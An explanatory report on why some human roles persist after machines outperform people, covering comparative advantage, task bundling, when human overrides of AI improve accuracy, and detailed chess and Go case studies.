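# Which human roles persist after machines surpass people in a domain, and why

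## What machine superiority means and why a human role might outlast it

Since the late 1990s, computer programs have overtaken people at one skilled task after another. Programs now play chess, Go and poker better than any human. They find disease on some medical scans as well as most radiologists do, and they translate routine text well enough that a person only has to correct it. In 2026 they helped prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Some of the people who did this work have fared much better than others. Chess professionals still have careers and an audience, and hospitals still want radiologists. Many translators have lost work, and the role of human partner in a human–computer chess team, once a hopeful model for the future of work, has nearly disappeared. Economists and computer scientists explain the difference in several ways, and their explanations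 lead to different predictions about which jobs will last, including the job of supervising AI.

### Tasks and roles

In this report, machine superiority means that a machine working alone does a stated task better than a stated human standard, which may be the best expert or the typical one. Both the task and the standard matter. A program that beats the world chess champion and a program that matches the median radiologist on chest X-rays can both be described as "better than experts", but the X-ray program still makes mistakes that many doctors would avoid.

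A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan or choosing a move. A role is a position that a person holds, usually combining many tasks with duties and powers. A radiologist reads scans, but also advises surgeons, talks to patients and signs the report. Economists often start from the task. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) reviews the task model, in which every industry has to complete a range of tasks, each done either by workers of some skill or by machines. A machine that gets better at a task may take it over, but that doesn't settle whether anyone loses a job.

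Autor (2024) contrasts London cab drivers with air traffic controllers in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*. Cab drivers train for years to memorise the city's streets, and phone navigation made that knowledge economically superfluous. Radar, GPS and two-way radio had the opposite effect on air traffic controllers, whose expertise would hardly exist without them. Yet radar locates a distant aircraft far better than any human eye, so the machine was superior in both occupations. It substituted for the cab drivers' knowledge by doing the same work, but it complemented the controllers' expertise, meaning that person and machine together do better than either alone. People still drive cabs in London, which shows that a role can persist even when the skill that made it well paid loses its value.

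Of the fields compared here, chess is the one where machines lead people by the most. Stockfish is a free engine (a program that plays chess or Go), and its developers describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. In their tests, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more points on Elo, the chess rating scale. Radiology is much less one-sided. In one experiment that Autor describes, an AI's predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the doctors, so more than a third of the doctors may have been more accurate than the AI.

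Mathematics is the newest case and the hardest to classify, because a person and a machine together produced a proof that no mathematician had managed alone. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude, Anthropic's model, with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The title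 of *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (Euronews, 2026) omits the human role.

| Domain | Task | Date | Degree of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Winning a game | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov | Complete, over the best players |
| Go | Winning a game | 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals | Complete, over the best players |
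| Poker | Winning at no-limit Texas hold'em | 2017 with two players, 2019 with six | Complete in those formats, over leading professionals |
| Radiology | Finding disease on a scan | From about 2017 | Partial: over the typical radiologist on some kinds of scan |
| Translation | Translating a text | From about 2016 | Partial: close to professionals on routine text in major languages |
| Mathematics | Proving an open conjecture | 2026 | Recent: proofs that the best mathematicians had not found, some with human guidance |

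### Six explanations

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain for people if machines did every economically useful task more productively. He answers that some would remain because of three limits. The economic limit is that even machines able to do any task can't do all of them at once, so it may make economic sense to leave some to people. The preference limit applies wherever customers want a person to do the work, and the moral limit applies wherever people believe that a person ought to do it.

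The domains in the table fall well short of Susskind's extreme, so three more explanations are possible. The person's skill may still improve what the machine produces. The role may include other tasks that the machine doesn't do. Or lower prices may increase demand so much that the field needs as many people as before. All three explanations become weaker as machines improve. This is true even of demand, because extra demand creates jobs only while each extra unit of work takes some human time.

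### Scarce machine time

The economic limit rests on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output than anyone else by doing it, even if it is worse at every task. Suppose a hospital's machine can read 100 scans or handle 10 consultations in an hour, and a doctor can read 10 scans or handle 5 consultations. The machine is better at both, but the doctor has the comparative advantage in consultations because she gives up only 2 scans for each one, while the machine gives up 10.

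Say the hospital has one hour of machine time and one hour of a doctor's time, and five patients need a consultation. If the machine sees the patients, it spends half an hour on them and reads 50 scans in the other half, while the doctor reads 10, for a total of 60. If the doctor sees the patients, the machine spends the whole hour on scans and reads 100. The hospital reads 40 more scans when the doctor does the consultations, even though the doctor is worse at them.

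The economics writer Noah Smith makes the same argument with dollar figures in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value as a doctor for an hour, against $200 for a human doctor. If the same computing power would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor loses $1,000, so the human doctor should see the patient.

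Comparative advantage determines who should do the work, but not what the work pays. Suppose anyone can rent a machine-hour for $1. A machine then supplies consultations at 10 cents each, and no customer has a reason to pay a doctor more than that for the same thing. A doctor who does five consultations an hour can therefore earn at most 50 cents an hour, compared with 10 cents an hour for reading scans. If machine time were scarce enough to rent for $200 an hour, the doctor could earn up to $100 an hour from consultations. The doctor has the same comparative advantage in both cases, but whether anyone can live on it depends on the price of machine time.

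Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this ceiling for a whole economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. A worker's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them at the task where replacing them takes the most. In the hospital, an hour of the doctor's consultations saves half a machine-hour and an hour of scan reading saves a tenth, so the ceiling on the doctor's hourly wage is the value of half a machine-hour. Restrepo also points out that comparative advantage doesn't always lead both sides to specialise completely, though it is often read that way. When one side is big enough, it makes both goods and fixes their relative price. With enough machines, the hospital would use them both to read scans and to see patients, alongside doctors charging 10 cents.

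Opinions differ on how bad this would be. In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive and on average end up higher than before such AI arrived, though labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic, with a guess of about 1 in 3 that wages crash below subsistence within 20 years. The disagreement depends partly on land and energy. Smith accepts that comparative advantage protects people only if AI faces some constraint that people don't. Computing power is such a constraint because human brains don't use it, but energy is not, because people need it too and AI's owners could outbid them for it. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor vehicle arrived, but this didn't protect them because the land and care they needed had become more valuable for other uses.

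Real work also comes in sequences, which the hospital example ignores. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and shows that assigning each step by comparative advantage can be a mistake when AI runs several neighbouring steps as one chain. A person may be the better choice for step three of five on its own, but using that person means handing the work over and then back. If coordination costs enough, the firm has the machine do all five steps.

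### Customers, law and morality

Some buyers care how a product or service is produced as well as what they get. Susskind lists aesthetic reasons (a hand-made suit), reasons of achievement (a race between people, which a faster robot would not improve) and reasons of empathy (a dying patient who wants someone to feel their suffering as well as treat it). Where such a preference is strong, the machine's superiority does not matter, because its output is a different product. But the preference can give way if the machine is better by a wide enough margin. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that never tires, knows the patient thoroughly and performs like a team of the world's best therapists, and asks who would still insist on a human one.

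Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, surveyed Americans about 940 occupations to separate objections to AI's performance, which fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which don't. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, respondents accepted automating about 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and 58% when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person. Better and cheaper AI therefore removed about two-fifths of the resistance, but respondents still objected to automating 42% of occupations. These are survey answers, though, and favouring a human in a survey costs nothing. A customer may choose differently when the human's bill is much larger than the machine's.

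The moral limit concerns what people think ought to happen, regardless of what they would buy for themselves. Someone may hold that only a person can bear responsibility for a prison sentence, or that a defendant deserves judgment from a fellow human being. Susskind points out that many such arguments rest at least partly on results, such as fairer or better explained verdicts, so a good enough machine would defeat them. Only an argument based purely on who decides can survive any improvement in machines. Law can also protect a role without any moral argument, by requiring a licensed person's signature. This creates accountability, in the sense that somebody must explain the decision and bear its legal, professional or political consequences. But a signature rule keeps a person in the post whether or not that person improves the decisions.

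### The rest of the job, and the demand for it

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, object to forecasts that count how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do, because "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". In their model, the effect of AI on a job depends on the cost of separating its tasks. In a weak bundle, AI takes over a task and the human job shrinks to the remaining ones. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, so AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing them. According to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, the things that hold a bundle together include a need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that only make sense when measured jointly. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies the idea to radiology, where somebody still has to judge, after a program has read the image,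 whether an abnormality in this patient calls for action.

Automating part of a job can raise the value of the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work whose tasks depend on one another, like the parts of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed when a single seal failed. A worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others, and doing those well matters more, so pay can rise under partial automation. But these gains may go to a small group. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that a strong bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while the less expert role that used to perform the automated task disappears.

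If a machine lets each worker do twice as much, employment holds steady only if customers buy twice as much. Autor expects something like this in healthcare, education and software, where demand looks almost limitless and lower costs would lead people to buy more. But farming went from employing about 35% of American workers in 1900 to around 1% in 2022, because Americans had no use for thirty times as much food. Using demand to explain why jobs last therefore requires evidence of how much more people buy in that particular market when the price falls.

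### When a person's corrections help

The remaining explanation, and the one most people think of first, is that the person still adds skill. Usually this means that a machine proposes an answer and an expert overrules it when it is wrong. But experts also overrule machines that are right, so the mistakes they catch have to outweigh the ones they introduce.

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the person catches and puts right, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overturns. Without a reviewer the error rate is *e*. With one, the remaining errors are the ones the person missed, (1 − *c*) × *e*, plus the correct answers the person spoiled, *f* × (1 − *e*). The total falls only if

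*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Corrections help only if they fix more errors than they introduce. This override condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. If a machine is 95% accurate, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors fixes 20 of the 50 errors in 1,000 cases. To do more good than harm, the reviewer must spoil fewer than 20 of the 950 right answers, so *f*, the share of right answers spoiled, must stay below 2.1%. If the machine is 99% accurate, the same reviewer fixes 4 of 10 errors, and *f* must stay below 0.4%. The reviewer must then be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

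Reviewers whose performance has been measured fall far short of that. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. If they had acted on every disagreement and correctly fixed every error they caught, they would have improved the results only if the machine was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. In practice they often sensed a problem but left their own rating unchanged, so the 44% overstates the share of errors they corrected.

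The condition was not met in the deception-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). People who saw the predictions of a model with about 90% accuracy scored 76% themselves. The override formula implies that they rejected at least about 15% of the model's correct answers, however many of its errors they caught. The paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found the same general pattern. Working together tends to help where people were already better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

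That pattern has exceptions, because the condition doesn't require the person to be good at the task unaided, only to tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz-style questions with AI teammates. Alone, the people got little more than a third right, and the best AI on the team got about three quarters. Together they got 81.7%, mostly because the people chose well among the AIs' answers. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from everything the AIs had offered.

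This sort of gain is possible wherever people and machines err on different items. On the AI safety questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%, but someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored around 77%. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's than two different models' errors did with each other, which makes a person a more informative second opinion than another model. But it is hard to know which source to believe, and the researchers' own rules for choosing between the collected answers did little better than the stronger source alone.

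Showing people the machine's answer can make their choices worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. A reviewer is there to catch those wrong answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure that avoids this problem by having a person and the AI decide separately, with a second person breaking any tie. When the AI was right, this procedure was right 10.4 percentage points more often than people given the AI's advice, largely because advised people seldom changed their minds when the AI correctly contradicted them.

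The condition as written treats all mistakes as equally serious, but few professions do. A missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second scan. With the *EduPanel* rates and a machine that is 95% accurate, a reviewer would spoil 95 right answers in every 1,000 cases while fixing 22 wrong ones. The review is worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer matters more than 4.3 times as much as spoiling a right one.

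## Chess: human–engine teams faded while play between people grew

Since the late 1990s, people have played serious chess under two sets of rules. Correspondence events and a few online tournaments allow players to consult an engine during the game, while the world championship and nearly every event with an audience ban it. Engines are equally superior to people in both settings, so comparing the two comes close to a controlled experiment on what happens to a human skill after machines surpass it. Chess skill lost most of its value in the events that allow engines but kept it in the others.

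### How far ahead the engines are

Players compare their strength with the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, that player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Two equally rated players are each expected to score 50% of the available points. The stronger player's expected score rises to about 76% with a 200-point rating lead, 91% with a 400-point lead and 99% with an 800-point lead. At 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is equivalent to about one draw and 49 losses in fifty games.

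In May 2024, Regan (2024) put the engine Stockfish 16 at 3,544 in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, when Norway's Magnus Carlsen was the only person above 2,800. The American Hikaru Nakamura, one of Carlsen's closest rivals, has a 2026 rating of 2,792 on the free chess site Lichess. That is 752 points below Stockfish 16, which gives the engine an expected score of 98.7% against him. Stockfish's developers have since measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 alone, and version 19 is stronger still, so the gap has probably passed 800.

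The exact figure is uncertain because engines mostly play other engines, and ratings from one pool of players don't transfer well to another. In July 2026, Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)* listed Stockfish 18 at 3,827. Another list from the same group of volunteer testers put the same version at 4,103 (CCRL, 2026).

Games at odds, in which the engine starts with a piece missing, measure the gap more directly. In May 2025 Nakamura played 16 fast online games against LeelaKnightOdds, a version of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero that its developers tuned to play without one of its knights. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move. He won one, drew two and lost 13 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds bots, considers this a good result. Other players from the world's top 50 had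 scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

Nakamura scored 12.5% with an extra knight, which corresponds to a deficit of about 340 points by the Elo formula. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) values the knight handicap at about three pawns. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he still lost by 9.5 to 4.5 when a bot gave up a rook instead.

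These were all fast games, and people do better with more time. Kaufman guesses that Nakamura would score about evenly at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Lower-ranked grandmasters need more help. At fifteen minutes plus ten seconds a move, Aleksandr Lenderman lost 14 of 18 games at knight odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

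### When players may use an engine

Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, proposed soon afterwards that people and computers should play on the same side. He called this advanced chess, and in 1998 he tried it in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, with each player using a computer. The match ended 3–3, whereas a month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers, so the computers may have removed much of his advantage.

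A centaur is a person who plays with an engine's help and has the final say on each move. Centaurs became famous through a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs running engines on ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with a machine could beat a strong machine alone, and even a strong player who worked with a machine less well. For years afterwards, writers on business and AI used the story as a model for office work.

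This view was reasonable in 2005, when engines were excellent at calculation but weaker at planning. But it rested on one tournament, and it holds only while engines have weaknesses that a person can correct.

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, tested the idea on far more games. They collected data from every official centaur and engine tournament up to 2017, identified 112 of the entrants, and compared how those players did in these tournaments with how they did in ordinary chess.

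| Format | Who chooses the moves | Share of games ending in a draw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The person alone | 39% | 40 moves |
| Centaur | The person, who may consult an engine | 54% | 50 moves |
| Engine | The engine, which a person selects and tunes | 77% | 70 moves |

In conventional games, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the player's own rating made almost no difference. The engine's rating made no detectable difference, presumably because anyone could download one of the best. With engines' help, players made conspicuous errors about a sixth as often as in conventional games.

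Human players still differed in how well they did in centaur chess, and those with a better record in earlier events went on to win more. A record one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points, about a third of the effect of chess skill in ordinary chess. Players' centaur records were unrelated to how well they played unaided. In engine tournaments, a better record went with fewer losses, though this evidence comes from only 122 games.

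Krakowski and colleagues suggest that the skill lies in choosing and tuning engines, partly to exploit an opponent's machine. But they searched widely for an explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments and found none. Some of the apparent skill may have come from spending more on hardware, since an engine's rating doesn't account for the power of the player's computer. Strong players also lost interest, and the average rating of centaur (human–engine) entrants fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014.

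The data end in 2017, just before engines built on neural networks (software that learns patterns from examples) changed chess again. Their effect is clearest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult any engine, database or book. Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd world correspondence championship. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) reports that he finished with two more wins than losses, and that one of the wins came from a clerical error. Decades earlier, Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

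Edwards's older wins show what a person could once contribute. Before a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, he found a new bishop move in a well-known opening. The move seems to lose a piece on a shallow search, and only deeper analysis shows it is strong. Edwards says a person had the idea and the computer confirmed it. A month later the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played something else.

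By the 32nd final this had become much harder. Against Sergey Osipov, Edwards planned to make Osipov push one pawn forward, a square at a time. Forcing the first step took 37 moves of manoeuvring, and Edwards believed the engines could not detect the plan. He thought he could force the next step too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another way and drew after 119 moves. He thinks long manoeuvres in blocked positions are perhaps the main hope that people have left.

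An even larger share of games were drawn in the 33rd final, 126 of 136, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, explains that all ten wins followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. The ten players credited with a win against him shared the title. For the 34th final, the International Correspondence Chess Federation wanted 17 qualified players but could find only 15.

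Correspondence players can reasonably reply that a draw doesn't prove the two people added nothing, since careful preparation and good hardware may be what earned it. A novice with an ordinary laptop might well lose in a world final. The final can't show how much the people contribute, because everyone in it is careful and has a good computer. A proper test would match experts against unattended engines, with the same hardware and the same number of days per move.

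Even so, most of the advantages cited in the reply don't come from a person's judgment about chess. Anyone can buy better hardware, and it would help an unattended engine too. Care in entering moves avoids losing a game to a typing mistake, but that risk exists only because a person enters the moves. Judgment about chess could still help, but the override condition is very hard to meet because the engine's move is nearly always at least as good as the person's.

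Engines still misjudge some positions. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes an April 2025 game in which Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela Chess Zero as easily winning. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a position the attacker cannot break into. A human player could see at once that the fortress would hold, which Stockfish missed, so a person watching might have improved its assessment. But Leela found the fortress without human help, and both engines are free to download.

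Chess also has a ceiling, because a slightly better player cannot win once both sides defend almost perfectly. A human partner could therefore still improve an engine's play slightly without changing the results, and a contribution that small might change results in a field without such a ceiling.

People still play correspondence chess as a pastime. Entries to the federation's norm tournaments, where players earn titles, rose by 6% in 2024 to 1,086, and another 180 people began the preliminaries of a new world championship in 2025. People evidently enjoy it, but that does little to show that they improve on the engine. The human–engine partnership never became the model for skilled work that its admirers expected in 2005.

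### When they may not

Chess between people has meanwhile become a much bigger business. As of early December 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju of India is defending the world title in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. They will share a $2.5 million prize fund, according to Kommersant's *Матч за титул чемпиона мира в Сингапуре* (2026), whose headline wrongly puts the match in Singapore. Salesforce is sponsoring the match, according to ChessBase's *Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match 2026* (2026), and Google sponsored the 2024 match. Both companies sell AI, which is barred from taking part in the contest.

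Chess.com, the largest site for playing chess, passed 100 million members in December 2022 and 250 million in early 2026, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Membership overstates the audience because it counts everyone who ever opened an account. Chess.com's *The Board Report* (2026) gives 9.7 million daily users for the first quarter of 2026, about 4% of members but 18% more than a year earlier. Users played 2.6 billion games that quarter.

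Viewers watched 3.9 million hours of Chess.com's event broadcasts in the first quarter of 2026, or about 24 minutes per daily user. Independent streamers also have large audiences (Nakamura, one of the most popular, talks to viewers while he plays), but the main activity on Chess.com is playing, and most of the demand for human chess comes from people who want to play another person.

In early 2026, more than 77,000 people voted on moves in a game against Judit Polgár, the strongest woman in the history of chess, who checkmated them in 27 moves. They chose to play her even though any of them could have played Stockfish, a far stronger opponent, for free on a phone.

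The investment firm CVC, which agreed in 2026 to buy into Chess.com, attributes this boom to *The Queen's Gambit* (a 2020 television drama about a chess prodigy), people who make chess videos, and moments that spread on social media. Engines had by then been stronger than any human player for well over a decade. They didn't cause the boom, but they evidently didn't put people off either, which fits the view that spectators and players value a contest between people for its own sake. That preference explains why chess survived but not why it grew, which took publicity, cheap online play and some luck.

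### Preparation and training

Engines have changed how grandmasters work. Before a big match, players and their seconds (assistants, usually grandmasters themselves) spend months using engines to look for new opening ideas. The engine evaluates each position assuming best play, so its evaluation doesn't show which positions this particular opponent will misplay, or whether their own player will remember the right reply three weeks later. The team therefore looks for moves that the engine rates as sound, that the opponent is unlikely to have studied, and that are hard to answer without help; then the player has to learn them.

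Good preparation can still trouble the best players in the world. The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026) reports that Sindarov admitted Gukesh had surprised him in the opening of their third game in Geneva. Earlier in the year, at the tournament that chose the challenger, Sindarov had produced a new idea in a line that elite players had tested heavily since at least 2018. The Spectator's *Sindarov wins* (2026) analyses that game. Both players had access to the same free engines, so any edge came from how people chose to use them. This is close to the skill that Krakowski and colleagues found in centaur chess, and it can affect games between people because the opponent must answer from memory and judgment.

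Some players dislike how much of the game this work takes up. Freestyle chess, also known as Fischer random or Chess960, shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements, so memorised openings are almost useless. It is unrelated to the 2005 freestyle tournament, and players get no help from engines. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) already had a Fischer random world championship, and in February 2026 it recognised one under the freestyle name for the first time. Magnus Carlsen beat Fabiano Caruana in the final after winning one game from a lost position (Behrend, 2026, *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*).

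Sindarov finished eighth in that event, behind players whom he has since overtaken in the race for the classical title. One short tournament is too little to show how much preparation helps him. The freestyle championship offered $300,000, against $2.5 million for the classical match, so the public, or at least the sponsors, seem to accept memorised openings.

People also train with engines. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka studied the period when this began, using 1.6 million tournament games by more than 50,000 players between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but spread in the Soviet Union only after 1989, so Gaessler and Piezunka could compare players with and without access to them. Western players improved after 1977, and players from the Soviet Union and its successor states began to catch up after 1989.

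Several other results suggest that the machines caused the gains. Early chess computers were more useful as opponents for someone playing White, and players' results with White improved more. Only players weaker than the computers of the day benefited. The gains were larger for people with few chess events nearby, who had lacked training partners. The computer was therefore a substitute for scarce human training partners, which is consistent with the finding that players with access to a computer entered fewer tournaments.

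Computers were an imperfect substitute for human training partners, because players with access to them became worse at punishing an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to having less practice at exploiting careless mistakes, which machines make less often because they don't get tired or lose concentration. The weakness matters because careless mistakes decide many games between people.

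Missing out on human blunders when training with an engine may be less of a problem now. In 1985, people who played a chess computer often had no human opponent available. Today they can find one online within seconds, at any hour, so they can train with an engine and still get practice against human mistakes. Top players make an effort to train against people. Nakamura's recent events on Lichess include a training match against another American grandmaster, Awonder Liang, although a laptop engine would have been a stronger opponent.

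### Mistakes under pressure

World championships are still decided by errors that a free engine would never make. The 2024 title depended on the last of 14 games, which seemed to be heading for a draw until the defending champion, Ding Liren, made a huge mistake on move 55. He resigned three moves later, and Gukesh became champion at 18 (FIDE, 2024).

Two years later, in the fifth game in Geneva, Gukesh offered to trade queens and reached a losing endgame, which ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) calls the first major mistake of the match. By the halfway point he had lost two games and won none, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026). In the tenth game, on 6 December, he missed his biggest chance of the match, and Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) records another draw.

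Time pressure adds to the strain on players. In the conventional games that Krakowski and colleagues analysed, the odds of a decisive result rather than a draw were about twice as high in rapid games (between ten minutes and an hour per player) as in slower ones, and at least three times as high in blitz (ten minutes or less). When players had an engine, moving from slow to rapid play made no detectable difference. The engine finds good moves in seconds, so shorter time limits do little harm to a human–engine team.

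The mistakes that make people weaker than engines also supply most of the drama. Near-perfect play in the correspondence final produced 126 draws, whereas tired people playing against the clock produce wins, collapses and escapes. Viewers at home can follow these games because an engine on the screen shows them the moment a grandmaster goes wrong, so they now know more about the position than the players do. This has made human judgment under pressure easier to watch but no less valuable, since the audience comes to see that judgment.

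### Keeping engines out

Competition between people depends on players not getting help from engines. Since a phone can outplay the world champion, a weak player with a hidden phone could beat anyone, and a strong player might need only a hint or two per game. Arbiters therefore search players and watch the hall, and analysts check the moves for signs of engine use. This work barely existed before the 1990s.

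Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, built one of the best-known statistical methods for this. An engine first evaluates the possible moves in a position. Call the gap between a given move and the best one *δ*, measured in pawns. In the simpler version of the model, the probability that a player chooses the move is

*p* = *p*₁ × exp(−(*δ*/*s*)^*c*)

where *p*₁ is the probability of choosing the best move. The numbers *s* and *c* describe the player. A low *s* means sensitivity to small differences between moves, and a high *c* means that the player rarely makes large mistakes. Both correspond to Elo ratings, so the model can predict how a typical player of any rating would choose.

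With invented values of 0.1 for *s* and 0.5 for *c*, a move 0.1 pawns worse than the best is 37% as likely to be played as the best move, and a move 0.9 pawns worse is only 5% as likely. Suppose the model predicts that an honest player of a certain rating will pick the engine's top move in 55% of 200 positions, or 110 times. The standard deviation of that total is about 7, so a player who picked the top move 138 times would be four standard deviations above the prediction, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

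Millions of people play chess, so some honest players will get suspicious scores every day. Such a score is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating. The statistics also provide little evidence when a player cheats on only two moves in a game. Somebody has to weigh them against other evidence and take responsibility for an accusation that could end a career.

The cheating problem extends to strong players. The fair-play figures in Chess.com's *Board Report* for the first quarter of 2026 list 40 titled players, including two grandmasters. In the best-known dispute, now the subject of a Netflix film, Carlsen suspected Hans Niemann of cheating in 2022, and Niemann denied cheating in their game.

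Correspondence chess organizers allowed engines because they had no way to police their use. Face-to-face tournaments could keep engines out because organizers can search the hall. Contests between people survive partly for this practical reason and partly because of what audiences prefer.

### Who earns a living

The top players earn good money. Each win in the Geneva match pays $200,000, and the players split the rest of the fund equally. If the match goes to a tie-break, the loser still gets $1.2 million. Carlsen won $250,000 at the Esports World Cup in 2025 and another $100,000 for the freestyle title, a third of that event's prize fund.

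These sums go to a handful of people and give little idea of what a grandmaster ranked 300th in the world earns. A prize offered by the Leela project in 2026 gives a small clue. The project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters and nine international masters tried. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only the American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14, after losing more than he won on his first day. No doubt some of them played for fun, but it is hard to imagine leading professionals in a well-paid field competing for that amount.

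Ordinary chess professionals have mostly made their living by teaching, and the growth of chess both helps and hurts them. Millions of new players are potential pupils, but online courses let one good teacher reach thousands of them at once. Chess.com's course business launched 55 new titles in the first quarter of 2026 and gained 527,000 new users. Its best-selling course in three years came from Aman Hambleton, a grandmaster with a large online following.

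But the site also offers automated coaches modelled on well-known players, which a million people already use, and new members in India will soon get one modelled on Anand by default. A local coach who teaches beginners now competes with an automated one that carries a five-time world champion's name and costs almost nothing per lesson. Better players will still pay for a person who knows their weaknesses and makes them do the work. Membership totals and title-match prizes don't show whether enough of them will pay to support as many coaches as before.

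## Go: professionals who train by imitating the machine

Go professionals had much less time than chess players to adjust to machines stronger than they were. Until 2016 the best Go programs played at amateur level, and by 2017 anyone could download one that was stronger than every human. As in chess, tournaments ban engines during games, so professionals study with an engine at home and compete without it. Archives record every move of the major games, so researchers can measure what players learned from the engines.

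In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. There are far too many possible games to calculate exhaustively, so professionals used to rely on intuition, inherited opening patterns and long discussions with each other.

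### From one match to an engine on every desk

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat South Korea's Lee Sedol 4–1, in a match that Lee and other experts had expected him to sweep. DeepMind published an article about AlphaGo's methods but did not release the program. Professionals could study its games, but they couldn't use it to analyze positions from their own.

That changed in February 2017, when the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated Leela, a publicly available Go program, with methods like AlphaGo's. The stronger Leela Zero followed within months, and South Korea's national team trained with it, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023). Players now usually use KataGo, which is also free. For any position, these programs show several candidate moves, with the estimated chance of winning after each and the predicted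 replies.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that people's decisions improve when they see how an AI reaches its moves, but may not improve much when they see only the moves.

### Better moves and newer ones

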